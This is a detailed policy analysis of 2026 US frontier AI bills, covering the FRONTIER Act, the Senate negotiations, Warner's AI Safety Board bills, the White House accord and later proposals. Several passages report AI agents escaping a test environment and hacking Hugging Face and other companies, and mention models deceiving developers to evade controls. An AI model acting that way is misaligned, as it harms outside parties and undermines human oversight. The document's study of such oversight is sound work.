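If meeting either test were enough, Alder would be "large" and Birch "very large". The bill therefore only partly closes the gap in the June draft. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have to report on its models, but however much it spent, it would not need a safety plan or an audit.

The definitions also appear to contain a mistake. A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition might exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly.

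The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the system to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. MIRI had raised the same problem with Romney's plan.

### Safety plans and incident reports

All three companies would have to publish a report when they released a new frontier model or substantially changed an existing one. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the company's safety plan. Alder would not need a safety plan, so it might have no assessments to publish.

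Birch and Cedar would each need a "frontier AI framework" within a year of enactment. In it, each company would have to explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, what results would worry it, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights from theft. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the company would check whether the company was following its framework, and the company would have to publish the findings with sensitive parts removed.

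Both companies would also have to register with the Commerce Department, name their main owners and pay a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete and truthful statement, so this is not licensing. Operating a frontier model without registering would cost $10,000 a day, and breaking the reporting or planning rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

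Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, starting when they had good reason to believe one had occurred. Theft of model weights would count, and so would loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The sponsors added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, other than in a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The escape of OpenAI models in July would probably have counted as "loss of control", though the bill does not define that term.

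The bill narrows the list of reportable incidents in one respect. The June draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which the bill replaces with harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The method Amazon's researchers found for getting past Fable's safeguards would probably have been reportable under the draft, but perhaps not under the bill.

### How an IVO would assess a developer

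Only Cedar would need an IVO, which would judge whether its plan and safeguards were adequate. The annual auditor would check whether Cedar had followed the plan. Under the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not explain how to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

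The IVO would report at least every six months, and its assessment would also cover models that Cedar used only internally. It would send its report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for Cedar to negotiate changes to the findings before the Under Secretary saw them. Cedar would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether Cedar's response was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar would have to publish a redacted copy and send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary.

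If the IVO concluded that Cedar's response was inadequate, Cedar would have to disclose this to the government, but the bill does not directly require it to carry out the recommendations or delay a release. The Under Secretary's rules might impose such a requirement, since they must cover circumstances "mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to developers or only to IVOs that break the rules.

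Carson objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this left the decision to release a dangerous model with companies that have a strong incentive to release it. He was right that companies would make the decision, although Cedar would at least need to have a written outside opinion on file when it did.

An IVO would have reasons to be both lenient and strict. Cedar would choose its IVO and could replace it, so an IVO known for harsh reports might lose clients. But an IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. Losing its license would be a much bigger threat than a lawsuit, because it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries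 caused by its willful misconduct. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent.

### Emergency orders

The most important new power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to Alder as well as Cedar, and could cover only certain users or uses, or require particular safeguards.

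The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If Cedar asked for a hearing at the last moment and the Secretary used all the time allowed, the process would look like this:

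| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Cedar receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for Cedar to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to rule after the hearing |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Cedar could shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing immediately, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing ruling. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Cedar the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing, so Cedar would not get an independent judge at this stage.

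Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Cedar might therefore have to keep a model offline for more than six weeks without being able to ask a judge whether the facts justified the order. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

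The penalty for violating an order could be up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. These rules would provide much of what the Anthropic case in June had lacked: written reasons, conditions for lifting the restrictions, a hearing and a way to challenge the restrictions in court.

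The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June export controls, because the rule applies only if such a risk is a substantial reason for an official's action. Officials who cited a smaller or vaguer danger to national security could still have used export law, with none of the bill's new safeguards.

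Another weakness is that the Secretary might not learn of a danger. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have IVOs. Incident reports from Alder and Birch would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on.

### The new office

In the June draft, CAISI's director would have licensed the IVOs and received the reports. The FRONTIER Act gives that work to the Under Secretary, along with the power to make most of the binding rules. A single line in the bill's definitions creates the position, to be filled by the Secretary of Commerce, and requires no particular qualifications. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the Under Secretary as "a new officer". Romney's proposed under secretary would have needed Senate confirmation and experience in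 national security.

The bill authorizes no money for the new office and gives it no special power to hire experts. It provides for fees from large developers, but these may cover only the cost of registration. The sponsors may have left CAISI out because the House Science Committee had approved a separate codification bill in June. If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have two AI offices, and neither bill explains how they would work together.

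One criticism is that the office could not meet its deadlines. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety plans, rules for licensing and supervising IVOs, and criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model or plan. The office would also have to set up confidential systems for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks by then.

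Federal law generally requires an agency to publish proposed rules, invite public comment, consider the comments and explain its final decision. Suppose the Secretary took 30 days to appoint someone, the new office took 60 days to find staff and write proposals, and the public had 60 days to comment. That would leave 30 days to study the comments and finish all three sets of rules. The criteria for significant changes might be ready by then, but the IVO rules almost certainly would not, because they have to cover conflicts of interest, testing methods, trade secrets and the loss of licenses. Biden's 2023 order had given NIST, an established agency, 270 days to write nonbinding guidelines.

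The lack of an authorization is less serious than it sounds, because Congress can fund an office without one, as it does CAISI, and the Secretary could lend CAISI's staff to the Under Secretary. But CAISI is small and had lost two heads since April, and lending out its staff would take them away from testing models. The criticism therefore seems right about the deadlines, but some parts of the system do not depend on them. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day. Large developers would need safety plans after a year even if the minimum requirements were late, because the bill lists what a plan must contain.

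A delay would set back IVO assessments the most. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, but the year would begin only when the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on June 30. If the first license followed three months later, Cedar would not need an IVO until the end of September 2028. If the rules were a year late, Cedar could wait until the autumn of 2029. The June draft would have started the audits after one year, but companies might have had to hire licensed IVOs before any existed.

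### What the second version gained and lost

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official in charge | CAISI's director | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Developers that earn little or nothing | No duties | Must report on models and incidents |
| Who needs an IVO | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Very large developers only |
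| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically on developing any AI model | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |
| Expiry of developers' duties | After three years | None |

Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in the sponsors' announcement that advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it would leave start-ups alone and cover "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That description fits the heavier duties, but the lowest level could include a start-up that trained one large model.

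Carson's response for ARI was friendlier than his response in June. He credited the sponsors with fixing some of the draft's problems and welcomed a way for the government to halt a model. But in its announcement, ARI criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could in fact report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, because the reporting system would be open to the public, but the bill would give them no remedy if their employer found out and fired them.

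Carson also objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports him. The new preemption is narrower than the old one, but it is permanent and would cover the main duties in California's and New York's frontier laws. Trahan's office named both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as targets of the preemption. On a literal reading, it is uncertain whether the bill would preempt them, because it bars state rules that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new.

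ARI was also concerned that judges might apply the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. There are some grounds for this concern in the section on incident reports, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" even if the model is not a frontier model and the harm is not catastrophic. A state might be unable to enforce a rule requiring developers to report injuries caused by a medical AI system. The bill protects state laws on how hospitals and other customers use AI, but only if those laws put no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models.

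The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action and no sponsors beyond the original six.

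## July to October 2026: The Senate talks and the AI Safety Board bill

While the FRONTIER Act waited in House committees, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block the release of dangerous AI models. Cruz's Commerce Committee would handle the bill. The talks had stalled by September 29, 2026, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat outside the negotiations, asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set binding standards. Cruz objected, and the Senate soon left Washington until after the election.

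### The incidents behind the talks

In July an OpenAI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out a task by itself, escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agent was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In August the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that about 700 agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over seven days. They traced 95 percent of the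 activity to a model that OpenAI had not released, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national requirements.

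People familiar with the Senate talks told the news outlet Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). It cannot have been the original motive, because the senators had been close to an agreement in July, but more likely gave new urgency to talks that had already slowed down.

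### From near agreement to standstill

In late July, sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but had put it on hold over disagreements with Anthropic. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed the report, listed two points of dispute. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", apparently a standing power to stop companies from doing something. The company had lost two models to a Commerce Department order a month earlier, which may explain the objection. In June it had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, so it probably objected to the form of the power rather than the whole idea.

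Cruz was reportedly considering a July 29 committee markup of AI bills, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. He called off the markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On July 30, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026).

For a few days in September, senators seemed close to introducing the bill. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they could do so as early as the following week. According to LaCasse, Semafor's sources considered the bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election.

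The next day Reuters reported the main terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would have covered the models with the most advanced capabilities, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their developers would have had a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court.

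A rule that requires a specific test tells a company exactly what to do, but it may leave out dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it. A duty of care can cover those dangers, but the company may not find out whether it did enough until a court or an agency judges its conduct, possibly after something has gone wrong. The power to block a model would have made up for that weakness by letting officials act before harm occurred.

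By September 11, the talks were in trouble again. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go and public concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, which frustrated him.

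### What the negotiators disagreed about

The main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. CAISI already had such experts, but it was small and had lost its director in July. The FRONTIER Act would have left much of the testing to government-licensed private evaluators. In July, the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Lau and colleagues described the proposed regulator as a watchdog that would vet models with input from the industry.

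The body that runs the tests largely decides what counts as unsafe. If the companies ran them, the government might have to rely on results from the firms it was supposed to be checking, the problem MIRI had raised about Romney's plan. If government staff ran them, decisions to block a model would rest on better evidence, but only if the office had enough people and computing power to test several companies' models at once.

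The senators also had not settled how much power the government would have. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He may have meant these only as examples, but if they were the bill's full scope, it would not have covered incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed Congress that summer and involved neither. The right to go to court also left open whether a model would stay off the market while a judge considered the case. A model might be out of date within months, so an early ruling could matter more to a company than eventually winning.

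The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which revived the dispute that had defeated the moratorium in 2025. States had continued to legislate, so supporters of state regulation had more to lose in September than a year earlier. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law on July 6. In September California adopted two more laws, under which the state will designate independent organizations to assess frontier models and keep a registry of AI auditors.

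Thune could bring a bill to the Senate floor, but an agreement among the three senators would still have needed support from the House and the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess. The next day, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", Solender reported.

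### Pressure from outside the talks

Without waiting for the three negotiators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September asking for a vote on their 2025 bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department. They argued that the recent attacks had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley also planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent Altman 16 questions about the attack, with answers due on October 1.

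Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16 with their minimum demands. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that states could add to. Signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had lost his race for Congress in June.

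The letter shows how far these groups had moved since October 2024, when ARI helped organize a joint letter with AI companies in favor of codifying a voluntary institute. No AI company signed the new letter. In their third demand, the groups opposed the override of state laws in the senators' draft. They wanted a "strong floor" of federal rules and did not want Congress to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. But their other two demands were close to what Klobuchar wanted, and the draft's power to block models went beyond anything they specifically requested.

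In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems. This would be useful in an emergency, but it does little to determine which models are safe. Lieu and Bill Foster were also trying to persuade Democratic leaders to create a special House committee on AI if the party won the chamber in November.

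Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted to go much further. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not. By September he was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led 19 colleagues in asking Johnson for public hearings with the companies' leaders.

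Sanders and Casar also had a plan for a Department of AI, a far bigger change than adding an office or board to the Commerce Department. The new department could have given AI policy its own place in the Cabinet, but it would have taken time to build. The plan also had little chance in a Congress whose Republican leaders were resisting even narrower rules.

### Warner's July bill

Warner had introduced his first bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced it as part of a package that included a bill under which NIST would lead a testing process aimed at AI-generated sexual abuse images.

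The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST, the Secretary, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies, who could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board would identify which capabilities make a model dangerous. It would also develop best practices, such as how to protect models from theft and how much to spend on safety research, but could not order companies to follow them.

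Under the bill's binding requirement, a company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, including the model's weights and the software needed to run it. Congress had established the center in the 2024 defense bill. Warner's proposal would have required companies to take part in a review similar to the voluntary one in Trump's June order, which also gave the NSA the main testing role.

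Under the bill, operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could also use a secure NSA facility to find out how an unreleased model might affect their systems. A hospital that learns about a weakness three weeks before a model's release may have time to fix it, although large organizations often need longer.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that could be modified to do so. Defining models by what they can do avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold. But the words "could be modified" might cover many ordinary models. A company's duty to provide access would also apply even if the board had not finished its definitions, so at first companies would have to judge for themselves whether the law applied to them.

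After 21 days, a company could release its model regardless of what the NSA had found. The agency would only give it "voluntary security guidance". *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, described this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. On the scale of powers from voluntary standards to licensing, the bill therefore belongs with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the category of compulsory access.

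Enforcement would be fairly lenient. The minimum fine for denying the NSA access would be $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The attorney general would first have to warn the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If a company released a model without telling the NSA and the attorney general sent a warning 30 days later, the company could sell the model until day 37, withdraw it and apparently pay no fine. Withdrawing an open model would achieve little, because people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

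The enforcement section also has some gaps. Companies would have to enter each frontier model in a public registry at NIST, but they could be fined only for failing to provide access, not for failing to register. A company that broke the access rule would be fined for each day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance. The bill also directs the agency to use resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had rescinded a year and a half earlier.

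NIST would collect voluntary incident reports from companies, researchers and others, and publish a database that did not identify those affected unless they agreed. It would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Other sections cover the growing number of software flaws that AI systems can find, and sharing intelligence about foreign threats to AI companies.

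### The AI Safety Board bill

By September, Warner wanted mandatory rules. His new bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have placed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Its main provisions, described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), differed in several ways from those of the July bill.

| | Secure A.I. Development Act, July | AI Risk Management and Security Act, September |
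| --- | --- | --- |
| Board | AI Risk Board in NIST | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| The board's standards | Best practices that companies may ignore | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Access before release | NSA, at least 21 days | AI Safety Board, at least 45 days |
| Safety plans | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

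The longer access period matters less than the change in the board's authority. Under the July bill, a company could ignore a serious problem that government testers found. A board that both examined models and wrote binding standards could have legally required the company to fix it. The right to examine a model for 45 days does not by itself include the right to block its release, so the board's power over a particular release would have depended on how strict its standards were and how quickly it could enforce them.

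The new bill would also have moved the main responsibility for testing from the NSA, an intelligence agency, to the Commerce Department, a civilian one. This would have suited tests for a wider range of dangers and might have made the results easier to publish. But the NSA has more experience with cyberattacks and classified work, and the Commerce Department would have needed to hire people or borrow them from other agencies. The department's treatment of Anthropic in June had also given companies and some senators reason to worry about how it would use more power.

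Neither bill's access rule would have covered most of the activity that prompted the legislation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, and nearly all the activity came from a model the company had not released. Requiring a company to show the government a model some weeks before release does not address the danger the model poses during testing. The September bill's mandatory safety plans and security controls might have helped if the board had applied them to internal tests.

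Mandatory incident reports would have filled another gap, though the 30-day deadline was long. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in. Unless officials had considered the attack an imminent threat to national security, the bill would have let OpenAI take longer to report it than the company took to disclose it publicly. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours in every case.

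### September 29 in the Senate

On Tuesday, September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, although it did not yet have a number. He had planned to ask the previous Thursday, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). Warner called the text "as pared down as possible" and said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. He argued that without safety, Congress might never get to deal with AI's effects on workers and national security.

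Two Democrats spoke in support. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, asked whether the public could trust companies to regulate themselves while preparing for some of the largest stock market listings in history. He thought they would have strong reasons to put profit first. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to the recent incidents and acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to address the risks. He described the bill as one part of a broader approach to keeping AI under control.

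Cruz's objection was enough to block the request. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on a bill with Thune and Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's version gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, that the United States was in a race with China, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

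Cruz's complaint about haste was fair. No committee had marked up the bill, and passing it that day would have given senators no chance to amend rules for one of the country's most important industries. His complaint about closed procedures was weaker, since his own talks had produced no public text by mid-September, while Warner had put a bill before the Senate.

The demand for judges raised the more substantial issue of whether a judge should rule before or after the government blocked a model. If a judge had to approve the block first, officials would have to show their evidence, and the company would have some protection against a decision made for political reasons. But a hearing might take days or weeks, and an open model could spread around the world in the meantime. If the company instead had to sue afterward, the public would be safer during the case, but the company might lose valuable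 time for no good reason. A bill could combine the two by allowing a short emergency order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it.

The objection is poor evidence of how much support the bill had, because a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent. The Senate did not vote, so no other senator had to take a position. Warner's claim that everyone wanted to act referred to legislation in general, not to his board. Some senators who wanted mandatory testing might still have voted against a bill that had not gone through committee.

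Some Republicans showed signs of interest in some kind of oversight. In a *Washington Post* article published the same day, Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release on national security grounds. Thom Tillis of North Carolina talked about standards the industry could accept for itself, perhaps with "some sort of a certification". Neither position amounts to support for Warner's board. The bill's backers would have needed several Republicans to reach 60 votes, even with every Democrat on their side.

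The objection shows that Cruz would not let a Democratic bill pass while his own negotiations were unfinished. His reasons were partly about which rules to adopt, since he was also discussing a government power to block models. He probably would not have accepted a revised Warner bill, because he insisted on dealing with state laws.

### The White House accord

Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House that day with technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Afterward Johnson praised a statement of principles in which the industry promised strong internal controls and both internal and external review. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to legislation. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

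The president and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed specific steps. The document said that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the voluntary commitments signed that day the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

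On December 3, about two months after the signing, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

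These steps could still improve safety. A good auditor may find problems a company has missed, and six companies can make a voluntary agreement much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the accord is weaker than Warner's September bill on the point Schatz had raised. A company that broke a binding standard would have violated the law, while one that broke a voluntary promise would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. After the export controls in June, that displeasure might be a serious threat, but it would be less predictable than a statutory penalty.

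The accord also gave Republican leaders an alternative to legislation. Johnson pointed to the industry's principles when reporters asked about regulation. This made the House's inaction easier to defend, but the accord did not cause it, since Johnson had already been resisting a House vote for more than two weeks.

### October

Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He expected Congress to be away until after the election on November 3. Schatz had said the Senate should come back early if AI caused a catastrophe before then, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

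Cantwell proposed her own framework in October. Both sides of the negotiation had reason to listen to her, because she had worked with Republicans on codifying the federal testing office and had led the opposition to the moratorium on state laws. As the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, she would also have significant influence in any markup that Cruz held after the election. An agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar might not win over the committee's other Democrats.

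## November to December 2026: Three bills that would let Commerce block models

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress starting in January 2027. In November and early December, members published three plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI models. The plans were a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff. Maloy, of Utah, was the only Republican sponsor.

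None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Since 2025 most Republicans had demanded preemption in exchange for new federal duties for developers, and both of Trahan's earlier proposals with Jay Obernolte had included it. The election weakened that bargain, because from January Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a markup. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Any bill introduced before January 3 lapses that day, so the three plans matter mainly as starting points for 2027.

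### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

The July version gave most of the work to an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the bill for including so little about the office. The revision would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could question a nominee in public and reject one who lacked technical knowledge or was too close to a company. But confirmation often takes months, and a president could still dismiss the assistant secretary, much as the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days.

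Developers would also be assigned evaluators, whereas the July bill would let a very large developer choose its own private evaluator, or IVO. An assigned evaluator would have less reason to fear losing a client over a harsh report. It could still have conflicts of interest, since people who test frontier models may hope to work for the companies that build them.

The revision's corrective orders address a different weakness. Under the July version, an IVO could find a company's response to a problem inadequate, and the company might still not have to fix the problem unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order. For example, if an evaluator discovered that hundreds of employees could copy a model's weights, officials would struggle to call that an imminent catastrophe, but they could reasonably use a corrective order to make the company restrict access.

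The revised bill would still set no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues judged it the least prescriptive of the three. Officials would therefore correct companies case by case. This would make it easier to respond to unforeseen problems, but a company might not know what the government expects until it receives an order, and two companies with the same problem might receive different orders.

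The other major change is that federal rules would become a floor for state laws, so a developer would have to obey the federal rules and any stricter state ones. The July bill would have permanently overridden state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal floor need not double the paperwork. If a federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, as the July bill did, California could accept compliance with it in place of its own rule, as SB 53 allows. Other states could do the same, but the federal law would not require them to.

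Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revision, and the change on state laws is a likely reason. His office had presented the July bill as a national framework, and companies would lose much of its benefit if every state could add to it. Trahan has said she is still talking with him. LegiScan lists no action on the July bill, H.R. 9925, since the House referred it to two committees on July 23.

### The SAFE AI Act

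This proposal's full name is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and asked experts to comment. Beyer said they were also working with the responsible committees. The sponsors released the text on December 2 as a discussion draft, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service, so the House has not yet referred it to any committee.

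The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also listed safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

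Testing before internal use addresses a gap in most earlier bills, whose reviews would have missed the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face in July. Government evaluators might still not have prevented the attack, because the model escaped during a test, and every new model has to be tested for a first time. But they might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, or at least known about the escape before Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker.

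#### Limits on the pace of development

According to Hashim and colleagues, this is the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, possibly faster than people can check the work. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

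The draft would let CAISI choose which of these limits to impose. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because officials can count chips or computing operations, but they loosen over time. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, the rate MIRI used in its comments on Romney's plan. If that is right, a company using a fixed amount of computing could build a model that would have needed about 2.8 times as much a year earlier. To hold models' ability steady, CAISI would have to cut the permitted amount by almost two thirds each year.

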